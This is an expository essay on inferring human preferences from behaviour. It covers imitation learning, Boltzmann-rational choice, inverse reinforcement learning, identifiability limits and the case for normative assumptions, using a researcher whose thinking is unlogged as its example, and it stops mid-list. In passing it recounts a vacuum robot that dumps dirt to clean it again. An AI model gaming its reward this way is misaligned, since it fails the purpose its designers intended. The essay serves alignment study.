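# Learning people's preferences and ways of acting from behaviour when most of their thinking is hidden and outcomes are new

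## What can be learned by watching someone act

Some machine learning systems are trained on records of human behaviour, such as an expert driver's steering, from which they must infer either a way of acting or the aims behind it. Economists and psychologists use a related idea, revealed preference, which treats a person's choices as evidence of what they want. A number of proposals in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, depend on machines that learn human values or ways of acting by observation. How well these proposals can work depends on how much can be learned about a person from their visible behaviour.

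A researcher might read a colleague's question on her screen, stare into space for ten minutes and then type an answer. If a program records her screen and keystrokes, its log will hold the question, a ten-minute gap and the typed answer.

Meta has collected logs of this kind. Roytburg reported in April 2026 that the company was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (*Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, 2026). Meta wanted its models to get better at ordinary computer use, such as navigating dropdown menus. It had suspended the programme by mid-September, after workers protested and an internal leak exposed collected data across the company (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

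### Prediction, policy and reward

From the researcher's log, a machine might learn to predict her keystrokes, giving a probability for each key she could press next based on the question and the text so far. It might instead learn a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and use it to answer questions in her place. Or it might learn a *reward function*, which gives a number for how much she values each state or outcome, including how much she cares about being right compared with getting to lunch on time.

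The same mathematical model can serve as a predictor or a policy. As a predictor, it only ever continues text written by the person being watched, but as a policy it has to continue its own. After one odd sentence, it is in a position she was never in, where the log of her behaviour is less useful. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies how such small departures add up. On the standard analysis, the number of demonstrations a learner needs can grow with the square of the task's length. The paper proves that this number need not grow with length if the learner trains on the logarithmic loss, a penalty that rises as the learner gives less probability to what the expert did. The proof requires that the total reward stay within a fixed range, and that the set of candidate policies include the expert's own and not be too complex.

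A system can also predict someone's behaviour well while being badly wrong about what she wants. In an essay on the pitfalls of inferring values from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks will predict her correctly 99% of the time. Another system may well score lower even though it has identified her goal roughly correctly, because it is slightly mistaken about how the daily work leads to that goal. Training that rewards only predictive accuracy can therefore favour the system that is wrong about what she wants.

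A policy that copies the researcher's behaviour perfectly still doesn't show what she wants. Christiano, who works on AI alignment, points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the researcher by her own standards, a machine has to know which parts of her behaviour serve her goals and which are mistakes, and a copy of her behaviour doesn't distinguish the two.

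The aims overlap in practice. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) note in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that a machine can use an inferred goal to predict a person, imitate her or assist her. But how accurate the inferred goal must be depends on the use. If a machine only has to copy the researcher, a reward function that misstates her motives is harmless as long as it produces the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) make this distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and add that when the purpose is to understand what she wants, the inferred preferences must match her true ones as closely as possible.

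### States, planners and noisy choice

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *state*, s, is the situation in which someone acts. For the researcher, it is the question and whatever she has typed so far. An *action*, a, is something she can do there, from pressing a key to sending off a finished answer. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state once she has taken an action. Her policy, π(a | s), is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and her reward function, R, assigns a number to what happens. Because an action can bring reward much later, the theory also uses a *Q-value*, Q(s, a), which is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and then chooses as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less.

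Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for whatever turns what a person wants into what she does. Formally, a planner p maps a reward function R to a policy π, written p(R) = π, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Two researchers may care equally about being right, yet one checks her figures and the other trusts her memory. They have the same reward function but different planners. An observer sees at most the policy, and more than one pair of planner and reward function can produce it.

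So anyone who wants to get from behaviour to reward must assume something about the planner. The simplest assumption is that people always choose the best action, which is plainly false. The most common repair is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, on which a person chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her, and the number β sets how noisy her choices are. Suppose the researcher has finished a draft. She can check her figures, which is worth 2 to her overall, or send the draft at once, which is worth 1. With β = 1 she checks with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is about 0.73. With β = 3 the probability rises to about 0.95, and with β = 0 it is 0.5. (Some works, including *Showing versus Doing*, divide by a parameter λ where this formula multiplies by β, so a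 larger λ means more noise.) For a given β, the probability depends only on the gap between the two values. It would be the same if checking were worth 102 and sending 101, whereas a gap of 0.1 would bring her close to even odds at β = 1. On this model, people make a mistake less often the more value it would lose them.

This model of people has some support. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists uses of it in explaining how people bet and where they look in advertisements. The paper also recounts a theoretical argument that a Boltzmann policy is the best one available to an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and can spend only limited energy finding out which are good. But the model treats mistakes as random. A researcher who skips the check every time because she overrates her memory repeats the same mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann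 observe that repeated mistakes distort inference designed for random ones.

### The person's part and the world's part

What follows from an action matters as much as the action. Write o for the outcome, for example that the colleague finds an error in the answer. The *joint distribution over actions and outcomes* gives the probability of each pair of action taken and result that follows, and it splits into two factors:

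P(a, o | s) = π(a | s) P(o | s, a)

The factor π(a | s), the policy, describes the person, and P(o | s, a) describes the world by giving the probability of each outcome once she has acted. With β = 1 again, she checks her draft with probability 0.73 and sends it unchecked with probability 0.27. If the colleague finds an error in 10% of checked drafts and 40% of unchecked ones, the chance that she sends an unchecked draft and the colleague finds an error is 0.27 × 0.4, or about 0.11. The corresponding chance for a checked draft is 0.73 × 0.1, or about 0.07. Over a longer task the two factors alternate, as she acts, an outcome follows and she acts again.

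If a stricter colleague takes over, P(o | s, a) changes at once. Her policy stays the same until she hears about the change, because the policy depends on her own estimate of P(o | s, a), which can be out of date or wrong. Reddy and colleagues developed a method for inferring such estimates from behaviour. They had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft to the ground, and used the players' actions to estimate how they thought the craft would respond. The estimated physics explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did.

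The frequencies in the log give the true effect of an action only if the recorded state includes whatever influenced both the researcher's choice and the result. Suppose she skips the check only when she knows that her figures come from a reliable source, and the log doesn't record that knowledge. Unchecked drafts in the log will then contain few errors. A machine that concludes that checking is unnecessary, and stops doing it, will send out more errors than it predicted from the log. Adaptive Agents, a website on the theory of learning agents, notes that work on imitation tends to assume, without saying so, that the demonstrator acts on what the learner can also see, and that this assumption fails when the demonstrator's beliefs are hidden.

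### Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) stated the problem for optimal behaviour; many later methods assume Boltzmann-rational choice. For example, suppose a machine considers only two hypotheses about the researcher. Either she values accuracy, so that checking a draft is worth 2 and sending it at once is worth 1, or she values speed and the numbers are reversed. The machine starts at even odds and takes β to be 1. The probability that she checks a draft is 0.73 if she values accuracy and 0.27 if she values speed, so each check shifts the odds towards accuracy by a factor of about 2.7. After three checks,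 the odds are roughly 20 to 1. That confidence depends on the machine's assumptions, which leave out the possibility that she checks because her employer makes her.

*Imitation learning* means training a system to act as a demonstrator would, without first inferring a reward function. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system learns to reproduce the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses the term more broadly, counting behaviour cloning and IRL as the two main approaches to imitation learning. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes imitation, which addresses how an expert solves a task, from IRL, which addresses why she behaves as she does. It adds that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform the expert. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient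 Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends imitation where people can easily demonstrate a behaviour but cannot encode it in a program, and the researcher's way of answering questions is surely such a case.

Alignment researchers turned to both methods because values are hard to write down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". The paper repeats a textbook example in which designers reward a vacuum robot for the act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Even designers who can name everything that matters may not be able to say how much of one thing to give up for another, a difficulty that *Apprenticeship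 Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) illustrates with driving. The researcher would have the same trouble writing a formula for a good answer, but she can produce good answers, and the hope is that a machine could learn from them what she could not write down.

IRL was particularly attractive for this purpose because it infers a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann say a reward function is preferable to a copied policy when the machine must outperform people, when it must work in new environments, and when people need to understand what it is pursuing. However, the machine should not adopt the person's reward function as its own. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that learns from someone's morning routine that she wants coffee should try to get her coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

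### Ten minutes, a wrong key and a new question

The researcher's log is a poor record of her, even though it is about as clean as such data get. The screen shows the state and the keystrokes are the actions, so nobody has to guess from video what she was doing.

She did most of her work in the ten minutes when she typed nothing. She may have tried one approach and dropped it, or remembered a paper that settled the matter. The log doesn't record these mental actions, which are unobserved steps of thought that change later behaviour. A system that maps the question directly to her keystrokes therefore leaves them out. Some imitation methods, such as the one in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), insert a stand-in for inner speech between state and action, but they cannot recover her actual thoughts from the log.

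If she means to type 0.2 but hits the 3, the log records 0.3, with nothing to mark it as a slip. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) treats such execution errors separately from bad plans caused by limited planning. The distinction matters because each of the three aims requires slips to be handled differently. A predictor of her keystrokes should expect slips at her usual rate, which will differ from other people's. In a study of 168,000 typists, described in Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*, the fastest also made fewer errors. A policy that answers in her place would do better without the slips. A method that infers her reward function and treats the 3 as a choice will infer that she wanted to report a number she believed to be false.

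Finally, suppose the colleague asks a question nobody has asked before, about whether to go ahead with a kind of experiment no one has ever run. The log contains no example of her answering it, so any estimate of π(a | s) has to come from how she answered other questions. P(o | s, a) is even harder to estimate, because the result that should decide the answer may be a novel outcome, one that never occurred in the data, and so the log contains no frequency for it, however long the log is.

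## Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Suppose the researcher's log recorded every action she takes, including her steps of thought, and was long enough to give the exact probability of each action in each situation that arises. A machine could learn her policy from this log but still could not deduce what she wants. If her planner (the way she turns goals into actions) is also known, several reward functions fit the log equally well, though observing her in other surroundings can eliminate some of them. If her planner is unknown, every reward function fits, and more observation does not help.

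### Different rewards, identical choices

The simplest planner always picks the best action. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that under this planner a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still lists the all-zero reward among the many that can account for the same behaviour. The first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms avoided it by choosing, as Armstrong and Mindermann recount, the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the most. This rule excludes the all-zero reward only because the designers preferred decisive explanations, a preference that nothing in the data supports.

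Noisy choices reveal more about someone's preferences than perfect ones do. If the researcher were Boltzmann-rational and cared about nothing, she would check half her drafts, so a log in which she checks 73% of them rules out the zero reward. With β = 1, we can also calculate the gap between her two options, which is the natural logarithm of 0.73 / 0.27, or about 1. We couldn't do this for someone who never made a mistake. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions that produce the same Boltzmann policy always rank every possible policy in the same order, whereas two that share only their optimal actions can rank the remaining policies differently, except in a world with one state and two actions.

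What the log doesn't show is the step at which she gets the value. Ng, Harada and Russell described this freedom in 1999, and it goes by the name of *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replace the reward R₁ for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The change adds γΦ(s′) to her reward when she enters a state s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when she leaves it one step later. Discounted back to the time she enters, that subtraction is worth γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Only the subtraction of Φ(s) in her starting state s remains, and it is the same whatever she does. Every Q-value in s therefore falls by Φ(s), which leaves the gaps between actions unchanged, and so a Boltzmann policy is unchanged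 too.

For example, suppose the researcher counts later rewards in full (γ = 1), a checked draft has a potential of 5, and every other state has a potential of 0.

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a draft | 0 | 5 |
| Sending a checked draft | 2 | −3 |
| Sending an unchecked draft | 1 | 1 |
| Total for checking, then sending | 2 | 2 |
| Probability that she checks (β = 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

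Her choices are the same under both reward functions. Under the first, she cares about the answer her colleague receives and checks in order to improve it. Under the second, she loves checking for its own sake and hates handing over the result.

A single formula generates all such rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it for a close relative of the Boltzmann model, *causal entropy maximisation*, on which a person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. Assign any value ν(s) to each state, and

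r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

is the only reward function that produces the policy π and makes ν(s) the value of being in state s, bonus included. (E stands for the average over the states that may come next.) In the researcher's case the two models agree. With ν set to 2.31 for a fresh draft, 2 for a checked one and 0 once the draft has gone, the formula returns the first reward function in the table. Changing the 2 to −3 returns the second. So the log leaves one number open for every state but the last.

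Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions yield the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by shifting reward among an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. If the colleague finds an error in 10% of checked drafts, a loss of 10 each time this happens affects the researcher's choices exactly as a loss of 1 on every checked draft would. Results with zero probability don't enter the average, so their rewards could be anything, which matters for outcomes that have never occurred. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results on causal entropy to much more general sets of states and actions, and finds that the reward is still determined only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in places where the policy never goes.

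Apparent randomness in a person's choices can be interpreted in two ways. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists who estimate preferences from repeated choices usually assume the person sees more than the analyst does, so a choice that looks random was the best one given what only she knew. IRL more often treats the randomness as part of how she chooses. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the standard forms of the two models predict exactly the same behaviour, so a log of her choices can't show which is right. But the answer affects how a machine should treat the 27% of drafts that the researcher sends unchecked. These were sensible exceptions if she had private reasons, but if the randomness is just noise, they were lapses, and a helpful machine should try to prevent more of them.

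### What a second environment adds

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if a machine uses the inferred reward only in the environment where it learned that reward. All the reward functions that share a Boltzmann policy favour the same plans as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. In the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, a model with 360 million parameters inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They covered much the same roads as the trips did, so the model was used in nearly the same environment it had learned from.

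Economists often want to predict how people would behave under a policy that hasn't been tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated people's preferences about cars under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under other taxes. Such a prediction requires the right reward function, because two reward functions that predict the same behaviour under the old tax may predict different behaviour under a new one.

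Suppose the researcher's software changes, so that checking a draft now files it away and nobody sends it. Under the first reward function in the table, checking is worth 0 and sending 1, so she will check only 27% of her drafts. Under the second, checking is worth 5, so she will check 98% of them. A machine that had learned the wrong function would predict her behaviour badly.

A machine that watched her under both versions of the software could tell which was right. If she checks 27% of drafts under the new version, checking must be worth 1 less than sending an unchecked draft. Under the old version, checking a draft and then sending it was worth 1 more than sending it unchecked. The difference, 2, is the value of sending a checked draft. The only remaining unknown is a constant added to the values of both options for a fresh draft, and it affects neither choice.

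A second environment helps only if it separates things that always occurred together in the first. If checking had still led to sending, the new version would have added nothing. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows this with two small grid worlds that contain the same kinds of cell in different layouts. The set of rewards consistent with unlimited feedback is strictly larger in one layout than in the other. A learner taught only in the less informative layout can fail in the other, while one taught in the more informative layout acquires a reward that works in both. Nobody has observed a person in a class of environments containing every possible set of dynamics, which Armstrong and Mindermann note would resolve this kind of ambiguity, apart from the harmless choice of zero point and unit.

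Economists often supply the missing information by assumption instead. Under what Kang calls the anchor-action assumption, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar, the analyst specifies the reward for one action in every state, and the formula above then determines the others. If the analyst takes sending to be worth 2 for a checked draft and 1 for an unchecked one, the reward for checking is 0. If the analyst sets both values to zero for convenience, the reward for checking is 1. The two versions fit the old log equally well, but under the new software the first predicts that she will check 27% of drafts and the second predicts 73%. So the anchor has to be true, and the analyst can't tell from the log whether it is.

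Without other environments or an anchor, even a slight change in the world removes every guarantee. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that optimising one instead of the other sacrifices little reward. They prove that rewards compatible with a policy in one environment can be the maximum distance of 1 apart in another, however little the two environments differ. For example, the researcher's reward for a checked draft could include an extra loss of 900 when the colleague finds an error and an extra gain of 100 when the colleague doesn't. At an error rate of 10%, these additions average zero and don't affect her behaviour. At 11% they average −10, which far outweighs the gap of 1 between her options. Ruling out such an implausible reward function requires a judgement about what people are like.

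### When the planner is unknown

So far we have assumed that the machine is given a description of how the researcher turns her wants into actions. In practice nobody knows this about anyone. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what can be recovered when the machine has to infer both this process, called the planner, and the reward function. They assume that it is given the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so it can already predict everything she will do and would learn nothing more by watching her.

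A person faces two buttons, A and B, and always presses A. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. The pair is *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some pair of planner and reward function compatible with the observed behaviour. If a person always presses A, we can pair any reward function R with a planner that outputs "always press A" for every reward function. This pair fits her behaviour even if R has her loving B and detesting A, so her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

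They then use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show how much reward this ignorance could lose her. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it collects than the best policy would. For any policy the machine follows on her behalf, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Suppose the machine presses once for her, and a press can be worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2. A machine that always presses A could have that regret, since B may be worth 1 and A −1. A machine that tosses a fair coin has a regret of at most 1 on average, and no policy has a lower worst case.

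Results of this sort, known as no-free-lunch theorems, are common in machine learning and rarely worry researchers. Nothing can be learned from data without assumptions, and the usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this remedy does not work for inferring preferences from behaviour.

### Simple explanations that are wrong

They measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three explanations of the button-presser are very simple by this measure.

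| Planner | Reward for pressing A | Reward for pressing B | What a machine would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: press A whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Nothing matters to her |
| Fully rational: take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | She wants A pressed |
| Anti-rational: take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | She wants A left alone |

The same three pairs are available for any person. The fully rational pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, so even her slips and bad habits count as exactly what she wanted. The anti-rational pair treats everything she does as the worst possible choice by her own preferences.

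These three pairs are all within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair. Any compatible pair contains a program for the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three pairs can be built from that program by adding a few instructions, such as a loop that searches for the highest number.

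A second result is that simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer a person's true reward function to its exact opposite. Suppose a planner and a reward function together describe her correctly. If the reward function's sign is flipped and the planner is changed to seek what it would have avoided, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour is the same. The reversed pair is almost as simple as the original, because reversing takes hardly any code. If a machine gave the two reward functions equal weight, they would cancel in its calculations and it would have no basis for choosing one action over another.

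The last step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is that the correct pair is more complex than the three simple ones. They argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An account of those people must specify how much of each price came from preference and how much from the irrelevant number, and the policy doesn't contain that division. Under the usual form of the prior, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability. If the conjecture holds and the correct account needs 100 bits more than the fully rational pair, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely, and no observation will narrow the gap because both predict the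 person's behaviour perfectly.

### Testing the argument

The premise about simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages, such as one in which the correct pair has the shortest possible name, but choosing that language would require already knowing the correct pair. Other measures of simplicity do no better. The fully rational pair can avoid a penalty on slow programs. It appears to consult the policy once for each available action, but its planner can detect that the reward function is only the policy in another form and run the policy once. A degenerate explanation can also meet a requirement that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex, by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the fully rational pair in the other half.

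The conjecture is easier to doubt. What a person would do in every possible situation is enormously complicated, and the shortest program for it may well contain something like a planner working on something like a set of drives, because brains might be built roughly that way. The correct pair would then be among the simplest. The theorems would still hold, because the three degenerate pairs would need only a few more instructions. But the pairs would be almost equally simple, so a small assumption would be enough to choose between them. However, the drives that evolved may not be what the person values, and Armstrong and Mindermann reject the idea that human goals are roughly evolution's goals.

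Another possible solution is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to please him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better cards. She calls in both cases, but the calculations behind the call differ, and someone who could inspect them might learn her motive. However, they would have to know which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, so this approach also relies on an interpretation. Asking Alice has a similar drawback, because her answer is another action, and treating it as honest and well informed is an assumption about her planner.

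The most natural objection is that people infer each other's preferences from behaviour all the time. A colleague who sees the researcher send out a wrong figure doesn't conclude that she wanted it to be wrong, and most observers would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and argue that it supports their view. The theorems apply to human observers too, so people who agree about each other's mistakes must share assumptions that they did not derive from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is without an added premise.

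This reply seems right, and it makes the result less bleak. The theorems concern what a machine can deduce from behaviour with no other premise, so they don't stop a machine that starts with the premises people use. But those premises may not be definite enough to write down, or to learn from people's judgements about each other. The paper cites evidence that they vary, which means that a judgement about someone else's mistakes depends partly on who is judging. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions in a survey can change what people report about their own values.

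### How wrong an assumed planner may be

Boltzmann rationality is one such normative assumption, and its users know that it is false in detail. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an assumed planner can differ from the true one before the inferred reward function is wrong. In their framework, the person has a true reward function R* and acts by a true planner g. The machine assumes a planner f and, given unlimited data, infers some reward function R′ that reproduces the observed behaviour, so that f(R′) = g(R*). The inference succeeds if R′ and R* have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard requires them to rank all policies the same way, which matters when the machine can't achieve an optimal policy and must choose among worse ones.

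| Assumed planner | True planners for which the optimal policies still come out right | True planners for which the whole ranking still comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None that differ from it | None (the ranking can be wrong even if the assumption is true) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | Only Boltzmann planners with a different β |
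| Causal entropy maximisation | No simple description | Only the same planner with a different weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann row is encouraging under the weaker standard. The machine will learn that checking drafts is best whether the researcher checks 55% of them or 99%, even if no exponential formula describes the pattern, provided that checking really is best and is what she does most often. In every other state, too, her best action must be her most common one. If she overrates her memory and skips the check on most days, the machine will mistake skipping for her best choice. It can therefore learn correctly despite almost any form of random error, but not when a bias is strong enough to change what someone usually does. A person's unseen thinking can produce such biases.

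Assuming the wrong discount factor causes a different kind of error. Suppose the researcher is very impatient, with γ = 0.4. Sending a checked answer is worth 2 to her but happens one step later, so when she chooses, it counts for 0.8, against 1 for sending the draft immediately. She will therefore send most drafts unchecked. Now suppose the machine assumes γ = 0.9 and is given the correct values of 0 for checking itself and 1 for sending an unchecked draft. To fit her choices, it must infer that a checked answer is worth 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. It concludes that she prefers unchecked answers, when she actually values checked ones twice as much.

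A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in the discount factor would do little harm, and left the case for later work. Their 2024 paper shows that however close the assumed value is to the true one, the error in the inferred reward can reach 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1, a distance at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. The reason is potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out under the assumed discount factor but not under a different one. Suppose a checked draft has a potential of 1,000 and the assumed discount factor is 0.90. The researcher gains 900 on checking the draft and loses 1,000 a step later. Discounted at 0.90, that loss is worth 900 and cancels the gain exactly. If her true discount factor is 0.89, the loss is worth only 890, which leaves a spurious gain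 of 10.

The same holds for wrong dynamics, meaning a wrong model of what follows from each action. The problem arises whenever a person acts on false beliefs, as the Lunar Lander players did. If the researcher thinks that checking hardly ever finds anything, she will seldom check. A machine that has the correct rate, and assumes she knows it too, will infer that she doesn't mind errors. Skalse and Abate find that no error in the dynamics is small enough to be safe, for the reason that the 10% and 11% error rates illustrated. They add that this fragility should extend to most planners anyone is likely to propose, because it requires only that the planner respond to average rewards or discount at a constant rate. Behavioural research suggests that people discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, rather than at a constant rate.

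These are worst-case results, and they don't show how large the error usually is. Some depend on reward functions that few people would take seriously. Skalse and Abate also prove that under any continuous planner, including the Boltzmann one, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a completely different reward, but their proof uses only people who are almost indifferent to everything. Restricting the candidate reward functions can remove the problem. For instance, if a person gets reward from only one kind of event, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong planners led to large errors in the inferred reward and better planners led to smaller ones. So IRL may work tolerably in many cases, but trusting it again requires a normative assumption about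 which reward functions people are likely to have.

### Learning the planner from data

Every fixed planner is wrong somewhere, so a machine might try to learn the planner as well as the preferences. In 2015, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a program that inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, namely planning only a short way ahead, or discounting future rewards steeply at first and gently later. The method depends on someone having listed the right biases beforehand.

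In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to infer rewards without a list of biases specified in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an early version of this work, describe a planner with many adjustable parameters that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. They also mention a variant that learns the planner by supervised training, which requires examples in which the reward is already known. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

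This work is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which concern a machine that learns a person's reward and way of planning together from a single stream of behaviour and favours the simplest overall explanation. Starting from noisy rationality favours explanations in which people mostly get what they want, and so disfavours the anti-rational pair. Training on known rewards adds information that behaviour doesn't contain. It also requires the further assumption that a person plans the same way when nobody knows her reward as she did in the training examples. This assumption can fail. For example, a researcher who is careful with low-stakes textbook problems may be hasty when her reputation is at stake.

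### Watching someone who is still learning

All these methods treat the planner as fixed, although people get better at what they do. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding that she likes thrillers, so her early choices reveal little about her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case mathematically. A learner chooses a series of actions and sees the reward each brings, while a predictor sees only the actions and must estimate the reward function as it goes along.

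The first assumption is only that the learner has *no regret* in the long run. This means that her total shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, grows more slowly than the number of choices she makes, so her average shortfall approaches zero. The predictor can then use a very crude rule and guess that her last action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses exceeds the learner's own by at most the number of different situations she can face.

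The predictor can find out what is best in this way but, in general, nothing else. The proof uses the person who always presses A. She has no regret if A is worth 1 and B nothing, and none if the two are equally good. Any estimate must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of presses. The assumption of no regret does rule out one reading that Armstrong and Mindermann's version of this person allows, in which she wants A left alone. But the older ambiguity remains, because the choices of someone who never makes a mistake can still fit more than one set of preferences.

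Preferences are easier to recover if the learner is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates and those estimates approach the truth, because her occasional inferior choices then show how much worse each alternative is. The predictor counts how often she has taken each action, takes the logarithm of each frequency, subtracts the average of these logarithms and divides by β. If the researcher has checked 73 of 100 drafts, this gives about +0.5 for checking and −0.5 for sending at once, which recovers the gap of 1. The method gives each reward only relative to the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the predictor's average error per choice shrinks towards zero when the learner's own estimates improve fast enough, though the guarantee is weaker if she takes some action only rarely. They conjecture that a predictor can also match her final Boltzmann policy at a comparable rate.

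The inference here depends mainly on the assumption that the learner ends up right. This assumption justifies treating later behaviour as better evidence of the learner's preferences than earlier behaviour, which observation alone could not justify. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it idealises people, because an exactly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the precise value of every action before adding her noise. It also excludes anyone who never discovers a mistake. If the researcher overrates her memory for her whole career, her estimates do not approach the truth, and the predictor will conclude that she prefers not to check her drafts.

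## Thinking as a series of unseen actions

Even a complete log of the researcher's thoughts would not be enough to determine what she wants, and her actual log has a ten-minute gap in which none of her thoughts were recorded. Computer scientists and psychologists often describe the thinking in such a gap as a series of actions. On this view, a person chooses what to think about next because it is likely to be useful, and thinking about it takes time and effort.

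A mental action is one of these unseen steps of thought. It differs from a belief, a preference and random noise. Suppose the researcher recalls a paper and becomes convinced that a figure should be 0.2. Recalling the paper is the mental action. Her conviction is a belief, which is a state rather than something she does. Her wish to give the right figure is a preference, which she had before she started thinking. If she then types 0.3 by accident, that is noise. The slip affects one keystroke and serves no purpose, whereas recalling the paper may affect every sentence she writes afterwards. She is also more likely to make the effort to recall it when the answer matters.

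### Deciding what to think about

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, worked out the mathematics of such choices for programs that play games like Go, which must decide which sequences of moves to simulate before they play one. The same description fits a person who has several options and doesn't know exactly what each is worth. It is called a *meta-level decision process*, and it has four parts:

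- A *knowledge state*, b, is the list of results that her thinking has produced so far. The list starts empty.
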